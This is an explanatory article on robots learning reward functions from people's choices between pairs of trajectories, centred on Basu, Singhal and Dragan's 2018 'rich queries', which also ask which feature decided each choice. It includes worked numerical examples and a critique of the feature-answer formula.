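# Asking people which feature decided their choice between two robot trajectories

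## What a robot learns from a choice between two trajectories

Preference-based reward learning is a group of robotics methods for finding out how a person wants a machine to behave. The person watches the machine do a task in two different ways and says which is better. From a series of such answers, an algorithm estimates what the person cares about and expresses it as a reward function, a formula that gives every possible behaviour a score. The robot then plans the behaviour with the highest score. In one version, the person also says which property of the two behaviours decided each choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) introduced this version in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* and tried it on a simulated car that learns how its owner likes to be driven.

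Engineers can also write a reward function by hand, but a small omission can make the robot behave very differently from what they intended. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but slid the whole table instead, and a simulated car, rewarded for high speed, that spun in circles and never drove down the road. Driving style is also hard to capture in a single formula because passengers' preferences differ, and keeping a distance that is comfortable for one passenger may feel too slow to another.

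### Driving style as a set of weights

A trajectory is a robot's movement over a short period, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. For a car, the state includes its position, heading and speed, and the actions are steering and acceleration. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. Basu, Singhal and Dragan use seven features for driving: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a term for staying in the right lane and a term against driving backwards.

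Reward weights, written θ, say how much each feature counts for a particular person. If φ is the list of feature values at one moment, the reward at that moment is the weighted sum

r = θ · φ

and the reward R of a whole trajectory is the same sum with the feature values added up over its length. The form is simple, and it has a price. The designer supplies the features, so a passenger who hates jerky braking cannot teach that to a car that has no feature for it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, count this dependence on preset features among the limits of the approach, and their own method allows the reward to be a neural network.

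Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one. In trajectory A it stays behind in the right lane, and in trajectory B it overtakes. The table gives invented values for three features and the weights that two invented passengers place on them.

| Feature | A | B | A minus B | First passenger's weight | Second passenger's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Distance to other cars | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
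| Staying in the right lane | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. For the first passenger, the contributions are −0.08, +0.36 and +0.08, so A is better by 0.36, mostly because of distance. For the second, they are −0.24, +0.04 and +0.56, which also total 0.36, but nearly all of the positive contribution comes from the lane.

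### Why ask for a choice at all

The older way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstration would score well. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they are hard to give on many robots. Palan and colleagues point out that the controls people use to steer a robot arm from a distance are noisy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people also cannot easily put a number on a single trajectory. Saying which of two trajectories is better is much easier.

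Car owners can usually drive, but they may not want to be driven the way they drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. They later rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognise their own driving. The style a student rated highest was on average more defensive than the student's own (p = .0121). Yet on each stretch of the route, between 80% and 93% of the students favoured the style they believed was closest to their own, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was.

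The study is small and its result is uneven. When the researchers tested the four stretches separately, the difference was significant on only two, and on another the favoured style was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The overall test also treated each person's choice on each stretch as a separate data point, so its roughly sixty points came from fifteen people.

Later evidence points the same way, though. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator on a moving platform and a digital copy of a real rural road. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rated ride comfort at 8.4 out of 10 for a passive style and 7.1 for a covert replay of their own driving, and satisfaction at 8.3 and 7.0. The computer controlled speed throughout, so the result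 concerns steering and lane position. In both studies people rated whole rides and did not choose between pairs of trajectories. The two studies support the view that a car learning only from its owner's driving would probably learn the wrong weights.

### From an answer to a belief

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how people choose. If they never made mistakes, they would always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. They do make mistakes, above all when the two are nearly as good as each other, and the usual model gives the probability of choosing A as

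P(A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

This is a logistic curve. It depends only on the difference in reward and on β, the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person's answers follow their weights. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of an error goes to zero. With β = 2 and a reward difference of 1, the better trajectory has an 88% chance of being chosen. With a difference of 0.1, the chance is only 55%. Each of the two passengers in the table has a 67% chance of choosing A.

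Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, so the algorithm has to fix the scale of the weights. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) treat the weights as an arrow from the origin and limit its length to at most 1. The algorithm then mainly has to learn the arrow's direction, which is how the features trade off against one another.

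The robot's knowledge about θ takes the form of a belief, a probability distribution over possible reward weights. Palan and colleagues start, where they have no demonstrations to go on, from a belief that spreads evenly over all arrows of length 1 or less. After each question q and answer a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | θ, q)

The algorithm multiplies the probability of each candidate θ by the probability of the owner's answer under that θ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the candidates might be the two passengers above and a third, with weights of 0.9 for speed, 0.1 for distance and −0.2 for the right lane, who would choose A only 28% of the time. If the robot starts with all three equally likely and the owner chooses A, the third candidate's probability falls to 17% and the other two rise to about 41% each. In practice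 there are infinitely many candidates and no simple formula for the resulting distribution, so Bıyık and Sadigh represent it by a thousand samples.

The logistic model never reduces a candidate's probability to exactly zero, so later answers can correct the effect of a false one. Xie and colleagues study a stricter rule, in which every answer deletes all the weights that disagree with it, and prove that a single false answer then permanently removes the person's true weights. However, the logistic model assumes that errors cluster where the rewards are close, and Xie and colleagues argue that reward learning built on it degrades badly when a large share of the answers are wrong for other reasons. It remains the standard choice, and Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) still use it in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

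### What one choice rules out

If people choose without error, someone who prefers A has weights θ for which R(A) − R(B) is positive, meaning that the dot product of θ and the list of feature differences is positive. The weights for which it is zero form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the list of differences. From the choice, the robot learns which side of that plane the person's weights are on, but not how far from the plane they are or where on that side.

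The first two passengers show how little a robot can learn from a choice. Both lie on the same side of the plane and at the same distance from it, so the choice of A leaves the robot exactly as undecided between them as it was before. But on a single-lane road, where the car can either follow a truck closely or hang back and lose speed, the first would want it to hang back and the second would not. If the robot had also asked which feature decided the choice, the first would have named distance and the second the lane.

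The same limit can be expressed in bits. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) notes that a comparison provides at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. The robot gets the full bit only if it considers both answers equally likely beforehand and the person answers without error. If the robot thinks it equally likely that A is better by a reward difference of 1 and that B is better by the same margin, and β is 2, the answer provides only about 0.47 of a bit.

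How many comparisons does it take, then? Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, work out a count for the ideal case in which each preference cuts the space of weights along a random plane. To shrink the volume of the remaining weights by x% it is enough to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

cuts. One cut removes half, seven remove just over 99% and ten remove 99.9%. Brown and colleagues add that nobody can draw such random cuts in practice, and the count allows for no wrong answers. Besides, a small remaining volume can still be wide when there are many weights. With seven of them, a round cone that holds 1% of the original ball contains directions up to 38 degrees away from its axis.

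### Letting the robot pick the question

Many pairs of trajectories would teach the robot almost nothing, because it can already predict the answer. In active question selection, the robot uses its current belief to compute which pair to show next. Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so the algorithms greedily look for the best next question.

Sadigh and colleagues introduced a rule of this kind for trajectories, volume removal. Volume here means the total amount of probability in the belief before the algorithm rescales it. An answer a to the question q removes, on average over the belief,

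E[1 − P(a | θ, q)]

of that volume. The robot does not know which answer will come, so for each possible pair it calculates the volume that the answer "A" would remove and the volume that "B" would remove, and takes the smaller of the two as the pair's score. It then shows the pair with the highest score. Whatever the person says, at least that much goes.

The three candidates illustrate the rule if we assume, for simplicity, that people answer without error. After the first choice, the belief is 41%, 41% and 17%. Showing the same pair again would separate the first two candidates from the third, so one of the two answers would rule out only 17% of the belief, and the pair scores 0.17. The pair on the single-lane road separates the first candidate from the other two and scores 0.41. The rule therefore picks the single-lane pair, even though nobody told the robot that it had confused the distance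 and lane features.

A slightly different form of the rule sums the volume each possible answer would remove, weighted by that answer's probability under the robot's belief. Basu, Singhal and Dragan use this form, which also works for questions with more than two possible answers. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, applies it to choices among any number of trajectories.

Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm constructs both trajectories instead of picking a pair from a ready-made list. It looks for a pair that scores well, within the vehicle's physical limits and with other moving cars on the road. In simulated driving, it approached the true reward faster than methods that did not select their questions actively and methods that did not construct them. The researchers then ran a study with real users. They also proved a bound for the greedy procedure. As Bıyık and Sadigh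 restate it, the procedure removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy once it has asked ln(1/ε) times as many questions. About three times as many questions are therefore enough to remove 95% as much volume. The proof does not account for errors from sampling the belief or from the numerical search.

The person has to wait before every question while the robot samples its belief and solves an optimisation problem. According to Bıyık and colleagues, participants in the user study by Palan and colleagues complained that this was slow. Bıyık and Sadigh shorten the wait by preparing ten questions at a time, but the ten cannot take account of each other's answers, so the robot needs more questions in total. However the robot selects its questions, each answer is a choice between two trajectories and gives at most one bit of information. To get more information, Basu,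 Singhal and Dragan propose asking a further question about a pair that the person has already watched.

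## Robots that asked about features before 2018

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had machines ask people about features, both to train classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, and to teach robots skills by demonstration. Those questions were about a task as a whole, not a choice between two particular trajectories.

### Marking useful words

In active learning, a classifier chooses which examples a person labels for it to learn from, typically the ones whose category it is least sure of. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, had people mark useful features as well. The task was to sort documents by topic, such as whether a Reuters news article was about company earnings. The features were words and phrases of two or three words. The classifier multiplied the number of times each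 one occurred by a weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold. A passenger's reward function is also a weighted sum of features, but it has seven features where the classifier had thousands.

A classifier trained on only a few labelled documents has little evidence for preferring one word to another, so it spreads its weights over many. Raghavan and colleagues first measured how much perfect advice would help by letting a program with access to every label pick the most useful features. With seven labelled documents, its selection raised the average F1 score from 0.36 to 0.48 on ten Reuters topics and from 0.07 to 0.22 on twenty topics from internet discussion groups. F1 combines the share of documents a classifier picks that are relevant with the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

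They then tested how close people come to this. Six graduate students and two employees of an information technology company saw words one at a time and marked each as relevant or not. The words for each topic included the twenty most useful features and others that were much less useful. On average, participants found 65% of the top twenty, and 58% of the words they marked were in the top twenty. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 38% and 35% on the same measures. One participant with no background in finance often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, yet she missed only six of the twenty useful words for the earnings topic. People can apparently be good at naming relevant features even when their overall judgements are poor.

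Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. They rated documents as easier, though, at 4.2 against 3.8 for words on a scale where 5 is very easy. Some found words hard to judge without context. One realised only after reading the documents that "ct" stood for cents, which makes it a strong sign of an earnings report.

In the full procedure, the person labels one document in each round and then judges ten words. The program multiplies the counts of the marked words by ten and retrains, so that the classifier relies on them more. The person does not have to say whether a word counts for or against the topic, because the program can work that out from the labelled documents. Raghavan and colleagues replayed their participants' earlier judgements instead of using live users, so that they could repeat each run several times. The table gives the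 F1 scores.

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and marked words | 22 documents | 22 documents and marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Marked words helped on every topic, but on four of the five they helped less, or at most slightly more, once there were more documents. The table counts documents but not the time people spend on words. At 2.8 seconds each, ten words take 28 seconds, so a round with both kinds of question lasts about three times as long as a round with a document alone. In the time it takes to label seven documents and judge their words, a person could label about 21 documents. The classifier does better with 22 documents and no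 marked words than with seven documents and marked words on every topic except Hurricane Mitch, where marked words make a very large difference. Raghavan and colleagues expect that people would judge words faster in a list, which would reduce the time needed. Still, their experiment is stronger evidence that feature questions reduce the number of documents people must label than that they save time.

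### Three kinds of question for a robot

Cakmak and Thomaz brought questions about features to learning from demonstration, in which a person shows a robot a skill, often by moving its arm, and the robot builds a general model of the skill from a few examples. Their 2011 paper, *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, gives the example of pouring water into a cup. From five demonstrations, the robot estimates where a pour can start, how the hand should move and where the pour can end. It can then ask, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the answer is no, the robot can accept a wider range of starting heights, or propose a start at a very different height to see whether the person approves. If height matters at the end, the robot can keep its next questions close to the demonstrated heights.

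That paper is a proposal without a human study, and it lists four kinds of question. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) uses three. In a label question, the robot performs the skill and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration question, it sets up a situation, such as a starting position for its hand, and asks the person to show the skill from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the hand has to keep a certain orientation.

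A label question has the same weakness as a comparison, because the answer covers the whole movement. If a person says the robot poured badly, perhaps only one part of the movement was wrong. A feature question asks about one feature directly, but the person has to understand which feature the robot means, and few people could say whether "orientation around the y-axis" matters. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot can show the feature instead of naming it, by moving its hand back and forth between two values while it asks.

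### What people asked, and how they answered

Cakmak and Thomaz put people in the robot's position to find out which questions they would ask. Twelve participants watched two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, which were abstract versions of making a sandwich, sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring. They had to ask the experimenter at least three questions, with no upper limit, and then perform the task with the objects in a new arrangement. Participants asked about 41 questions each on average, of which 82% were about features, 14% were label questions and 4% were demonstration questions.

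The 82% includes every question that asked in general terms about some aspect of the task. Only 28% of these feature questions, or about 23% of all questions, asked whether a feature mattered at all. Another 35% of the feature questions asked whether a feature had to have a certain value, as when a participant held up a green circle and asked whether the top one had to be green. A further 27% asked whether a feature could have a certain value, and 10% asked what values were possible. The instructions may also have influenced the result. Participants knew that the researchers wanted ideas for robots' questions, and they were not supposed to ask what the tasks were for.

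In the second study, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot with two arms and an expressive head. They guided its arm through two demonstrations of each skill and then asked whether it had any questions. Simon asked two label questions about pouring cereal, two demonstration questions about adding salt and two feature questions about pouring a soft drink. In the feature questions, it asked whether it should keep the bottle's orientation at the start and whether it could pour from different heights. At the end, the participants ranked the three kinds of question.

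| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Participants who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Participants who ranked it hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Average seconds for Simon to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Average seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature questions were the smartest, and the differences in this ranking were statistically significant (p = 0.001). Label questions ranked as the easiest, but the differences in ease were not significant (p = 0.21). One participant said that the label question was obvious but the feature question "actually made me think". The average answering time for feature questions was high mainly because a few participants did not understand Simon and the experimenter had to repeat the question. Without those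 cases, the average falls to 4.1 seconds, close to the time for label questions. Simon also took less time to ask a feature question because it did not have to perform the whole skill, so feature and label questions each took about 17 seconds from start to finish.

None of this shows that Simon would have learned more from feature questions, because its questions followed a script and no learning algorithm processed the answers. When participants ranked the kinds of question by how informative they were for the robot, the rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.94). Simon also asked each kind of question about only one skill, so the rankings may partly reflect differences between the skills, although Cakmak and Thomaz chose three very similar ones.

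### A feature that matters and a feature that decides

The robots in these papers ask whether a feature matters to a task, or what values it may take, but not which feature decided a particular choice. Researchers call both kinds of question "feature queries", but the same person can answer them very differently.

The two invented passengers give distance to other cars weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the robot asks whether distance matters to them, both can truthfully say yes, so their answers don't help the robot tell them apart. Asking which feature decided their choice would separate them.

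Conversely, if two trajectories keep exactly the same distance from other cars, distance cannot have decided the choice between them, even for the first passenger, who cares about it most. Whether a feature matters to a person depends only on that person's weights, but which feature decides a choice also depends on the pair of trajectories. Besides, people who teach a robot to pour will mostly agree on whether the height of the bottle matters, because they all want the drink in the cup, while passengers have no such common standard for driving style.

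### "About equal" as an answer

Researchers also looked for more informative answers to the comparison itself. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, argued that people often cannot say which of two options they prefer. Forcing them to choose produces noisy answers, so the robot has to ask more questions. But people can tell when a comparison is difficult, and that difficulty suggests that the two options are about equally good.

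The researchers therefore added a third answer, "About Equal". They work with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. If c(x) and c(y) are the costs of the two options for a particular person, the model makes the probability of this answer proportional to

exp(−(c(x) − c(y))² / ε²)

where ε says how large a difference the person tends to overlook. The answer is most likely when the costs are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart. The robot does not know ε, so each of its hypotheses combines a possible cost function with a possible ε. Their algorithm, CLAUS, chooses questions to separate the cost functions and does not try to find out the person's ε.

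Holladay and colleagues wanted a task with a known cost function, so their user study asked participants which of two lines was longer instead of showing them a robot's movements. The study suggested that CLAUS needs fewer questions than algorithms that force a choice and is nearly as accurate. But lines differ only in length, so the study did not test the uncertainty a person may feel when one way of driving is better in some respects and worse in others. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) still call the integration of people's uncertainty about their preferences underexplored.

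If the cost is a weighted sum of features, a choice shows which side of a plane the person's weights are on, while "About Equal" suggests that they are close to the plane. But the answer still depends on the total difference in cost between the two trajectories. Both invented passengers prefer staying behind by the same margin of 0.36, so they are equally likely to answer "About Equal" if they have the same ε. The robot therefore cannot use that answer to tell which of them it is driving.

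An answer that names a feature could distinguish between candidate sets of reward weights, but the robot needs a way to turn that name into evidence about them. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied a marked word's count by ten. This leaves room for mistakes because the unmarked words still count, but the factor is fixed and does not depend on how likely the person's answer was. Widening the range of heights at which a pour can start changes the model of a skill and does not apply to preferences. To use Bayes' rule, the robot needs P(a | θ, q), the probability of each possible answer a to question q under each candidate set of weights θ. For example, it would have to calculate how likely a passenger with given weights is to name speed after watching a given pair of trajectories. Basu and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018.

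## The 2018 proposal to ask which feature decided the choice

Basu and colleagues presented their method at HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. It then asks the decisive-feature question, which is what feature was "most responsible" for the person liking one trajectory more than the other. The person picks one of the features in the robot's reward function, which has seven for driving. A comparison and a decisive-feature question about the same pair make up a rich query. If the person answers "I don't know" to the feature question, the robot learns from the comparison alone.

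A rich query takes no more watching than a comparison, because the person has already seen both trajectories when the robot asks about the feature. Both trajectories start from the same situation and face the same traffic. The answer gives the chosen trajectory and the deciding feature, for example "A" and "distance".

Basu's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, places rich queries between comparisons and demonstrations. A demonstration implies that the person prefers the trajectory shown to every other possible one, while a comparison implies only that they prefer it to one other. The dissertation also suggests another follow-up question after a comparison, which is whether the choice would have changed if the other car had behaved differently.

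### The probability of naming a feature

The comparison model already assumes that people usually pick the best option, and more reliably when it is clearly the best. Basu traces this assumption to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom and applies it to any question with a list of possible answers. A person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's value to them. The options are trajectories in a comparison, with U as their reward, and features in a decisive-feature question.

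The value of a feature as an answer is its weight times the size of the difference between the trajectories in that feature. Let Δᵢ be the difference in feature i, with the feature values added up over each trajectory. The probability of naming feature i is then

P(i | θ, q) = exp(β θᵢ |Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β θⱼ |Δⱼ|)

where the sum runs over all the features on the list. This β is a separate rationality coefficient, because people may be better at choosing a trajectory than at explaining the choice. People who make no errors always name the feature with the highest value of θᵢ |Δᵢ|. When the weights are positive, this value is the size of the feature's contribution, regardless of which trajectory the contribution favours.

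Dividing the probability of naming feature i by the probability of naming feature j gives the odds between them:

exp(β (θᵢ |Δᵢ| − θⱼ |Δⱼ|))

A person who makes no errors therefore names feature i only if its contribution is at least as large as that of every other feature. With seven features, one answer gives the robot six such inequalities, in addition to the one from the comparison. When the weights are positive, each inequality corresponds to a plane through the origin, like the plane for a comparison, and rules out the weights on one side.

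The inequalities compare contributions, so what the robot learns about the weights depends on the pair it shows. If two trajectories differ by 2 in distance and 1 in speed, the answer "distance" means the weight on distance is at least half the weight on speed. If they differ by 20 in distance and 1 in speed, almost everyone would name distance and the robot would learn very little. Decisive-feature questions work best on pairs where several features have similar contributions under the robot's current belief.

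### How much a rich query can reveal

A comparison has two possible answers and a decisive-feature question about driving has seven, so a rich query, which asks both, has 14. If the robot considers all 14 equally likely beforehand and people answer without error, it gains log₂(14), or about 3.8 bits, with one bit from the comparison and 2.8 from the feature. Each rich query would then rule out all but 1/14 of the probability in the robot's belief, and two would rule out all but 1/196. It would take eight perfect comparisons to narrow the belief that far.

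The real figure is lower. One of the seven features is a term against driving backwards, and if neither car reverses, that feature cannot decide the choice of a person who makes no errors. This leaves 12 possible answers and a ceiling of about 3.6 bits. Errors and answers that the robot could have predicted lower the figure further.

### A worked example

Suppose a car shows its owner two trajectories, A and B, that differ in three features. The differences, A minus B, are −1 for speed, +2 for distance from other cars and +1 for lane-keeping. The car has three equally likely candidates for the owner's weights, and both rationality coefficients are 2. The table shows how someone with each set of weights would answer.

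| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for speed, distance, lane-keeping | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Contributions | −0.2, +1.8, +0.4 | −0.2, +0.8, +0.9 | −0.9, +0.8, +0.2 |
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of choosing A | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Probability of naming speed | 4% | 12% | 48% |
| Probability of naming distance | 91% | 40% | 40% |
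| Probability of naming lane-keeping | 6% | 48% | 12% |

The owner is more likely to choose A under all three candidates, but only slightly under H3, so the choice of A mainly lowers the probability of H3. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of H1, H2 and H3 from one third each to 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22. The robot still cannot tell whether the owner cares most about distance (H1) or lane-keeping (H2).

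If the owner also names distance, the robot multiplies these numbers by 0.91, 0.40 and 0.40 and rescales again. The belief becomes 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The next table shows the belief after each possible feature answer from an owner who chose A.

| Answer | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no feature question | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A, distance | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A, lane-keeping | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
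| A, speed | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Each feature answer makes a different candidate the most likely. The answer "distance" does not change the odds between H2 and H3, because both give it the same probability. It is also weaker evidence than "lane-keeping", even though the owner would be much more likely to name distance under H1 than lane-keeping under H2. An owner with the weights of H2 or H3 would still name distance 40% of the time, because its contribution of 0.8 is close to the largest, 0.9.

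Averaged over all possible answers, the comparison alone gives the robot about 0.20 bits of information about the owner's weights, and the rich query gives it about 0.47. The extra question more than doubles the information, but the total is still far below the maximum of 2.6 bits for a rich query with three features. If the owner never made errors, the answers "A" and "distance" would leave H1 as the only candidate.

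### Are the two answers independent?

In the example, the robot calculates the probability of an answer such as "A, distance" by multiplying the probability of choosing A by the probability of naming distance. This is correct only if the two answers are independent given the person's weights, meaning that if the robot knew the weights, learning which trajectory the person chose would not help it predict which feature they name.

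Basu and colleagues call this a design choice and point out its advantage: people can identify the main feature without getting the comparison right. Someone with the weights of H3 is almost indifferent between A and B and chooses B 45% of the time. Speed contributes most in either case, and the robot can learn this even if the person chooses the slightly worse trajectory.

But the assumption does not fit the robot's question. A person with H3's weights likes speed, which counts against A because A is slower. If this person chooses A anyway, it is mainly because of distance. It would be odd to reply that speed was most responsible for preferring the slower car, yet the model gives that reply a probability of 48%.

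The alternative that Basu and colleagues mention makes the feature answer depend on the comparison answer. A feature would then be a probable answer only if the sign of its contribution fits, so that it favours the trajectory the person chose. They do not write out a formula, but a simple one keeps the sign of the contribution:

P(i | θ, q, A) ∝ exp(β θᵢ Δᵢ)

For a person who chose B, the sign in the exponent is reversed. With this formula, the probability that someone with the weights of H3 names distance after choosing A rises from 40% to 75%. The belief after "A, distance" becomes 0.53, 0.23 and 0.24. The answer therefore raises the probability of H3 slightly, from 0.22 after the comparison alone to 0.24, whereas under independence the same answer lowered it to 0.15.

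A stricter version of the alternative would give zero probability to any feature that favours the rejected trajectory. One mistaken comparison could then permanently rule out the person's true weights, as under the strict rule that Xie and colleagues studied. The formula above gives such features a low but nonzero probability.

### Features that people dislike

The formula for naming a feature takes the absolute value of the difference in that feature, but not of its weight. This doesn't matter in the worked example, where all the weights are positive. With a negative weight, the exponent is negative, so the larger the difference in that feature, the less likely the person is to name it. People would then almost never say that something they strongly dislike decided their choice.

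Negative weights are common. Palan and colleagues' evenly spread starting belief gives each weight an even chance of being negative. Basu's dissertation defines the driving feature for other cars as a bell-shaped curve that is highest when the cars are closest, and the road-edge feature in the rich-query experiments also rises towards the edge. Unless the program reversed the signs, a careful driver has negative weights on both features.

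Suppose a passenger has a weight of −0.9 on closeness to other cars, and B passes another car closely while A does not. The trajectories differ by 1 in that feature and are identical in the other six, and β is 2. Under the printed formula, this passenger names closeness to other cars only 3% of the time and each of the other six features about 16% of the time.

When Basu and colleagues estimate β from people's answers, they instead take the absolute value of the whole product of coefficient, weight and difference. The estimation formula otherwise has the same structure as the learning model, multiplying the probability of the comparison answer by the probability of the feature answer. With this change, the passenger above names closeness to other cars 50% of the time.

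The estimation formula also fits the paper's explanation better. The paper assumes that people name the feature that best accounts for the difference in reward, and a strongly disliked feature can account for a large difference. Its discussion of the alternative to independence contrasts the sign of the weighted difference with its absolute value, which again suggests an absolute value around the product. The printed position of the weight is therefore probably a notation mistake. But Basu's dissertation repeats both formulas unchanged, and the text does not make clear which one the learning program used. The simulations could not have exposed such a mistake if the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the robot used to interpret them.

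The absolute value of the product has a weakness too. It gives the same probability of naming speed to a person who loves speed and to one who hates it equally, so the feature answer doesn't show the direction of the preference. For example, a new candidate, H4, has weights of −0.9 for speed, 0.4 for distance and 0.2 for lane-keeping. The robot considers H3 and H4 equally likely and shows the same pair as before. The owner chooses A, the slower trajectory, and names speed.

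| Exponent in the formula, apart from β | H3 names speed | H4 names speed | Belief in H4 after "A, speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times absolute difference, as printed | 48% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Absolute value of weight times difference | 48% | 48% | 0.64 |
| Signed contribution in favour of the chosen trajectory | 3% | 48% | 0.97 |

The comparison alone raises the probability of H4 to 0.64, because someone who dislikes speed is more likely to choose A. The printed formula then reduces it to 0.08, so the robot concludes that the owner almost certainly likes speed. Using the absolute value of the product leaves the probability at 0.64. Only the signed version reflects the ordinary meaning of the answer, that the owner chose A because it was slower.

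The signed contribution models the question Basu and colleagues asked better than the absolute value of the product does, although the absolute value is the better reading of what they intended. The signed contribution can also represent a disliked feature while keeping the robustness of the logistic curve, but it does not treat the two answers as independent.

Another solution is to have people say which direction they want. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches a single trajectory and says how to improve it, for example by moving farther from the stove. The learning method assumes that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the original, and that this improvement is probably better than the others the person could have asked for. The second assumption serves the same purpose as the six inequalities in a rich query,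 but the robot does not have to infer whether the person wants more or less of the feature.

### What people have to notice and name

Even with the sign corrected, the model works only if people can understand the robot's features and someone can explain them. Basu and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Features that a neural network learns directly from sensor data often do not meet this condition. Passengers can also choose only from the listed features, so someone who disliked the way a car braked has to pick the nearest one, perhaps speed. The robot then treats that answer as evidence about the weight on speed.

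The list can mislead even when every item on it is easy to understand. Three of the seven driving features concern the car's position across the road: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road's edge and staying in the right lane. A passenger who wants the car to keep to its lane might name any of them. Suppose the designer splits the lane feature for someone with H2's weights, so that two features contribute 0.45 each instead of one contributing 0.9. The person's overall preference is the same, but distance now contributes the most, at 0.8, so someone who answers without error would name it instead of lane-keeping.

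The robot's version of a feature can also differ from what its name suggests. The bell-shaped curve for the road's edge is symmetric, so a car just outside the road gets the same value as a car just inside it, though passengers would see a clear difference. Basu mentions this flaw in the dissertation and uses a corrected feature in the later chapters.

Another problem arises when most features are identical in both trajectories. Since exp(0) is 1, the model still gives each identical feature a real chance of being the answer. Suppose two trajectories differ only in distance, by 1, and the robot is trying to tell whether a person's weight on distance is 0.9 or 0.4. With seven features and β = 2, the model predicts that the person will name distance 50% of the time if the weight is 0.9 and 27% of the time if it is 0.4. But people who can see that only distance has changed will almost always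 name it, whatever their weight. The robot would still treat this answer as evidence for the higher weight and raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.65. This situation could be common, because Basu and colleagues found that their algorithm favours pairs that differ in very few features. Leaving the identical features out of the sum would solve the problem.

The model adds up each feature over the whole trajectory, so a car that brakes sharply and then speeds up can have the same total speed as one that drives steadily. The difference in total speed is then zero, even though the braking may have decided the passenger's choice.

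The robot also has to assume that people name the feature that influenced their choice. They may have chosen on a general impression and looked for a reason only when asked. In Basu's formulation, the person does not know how the robot uses the answers, but someone who realises that it is learning might try to teach it by naming the feature that the car most needs to improve, even if another feature decided the choice. The wording of the question could encourage this. A diagram in the dissertation shortens it to "Which feature matters?", which a passenger could easily answer with a general priority.

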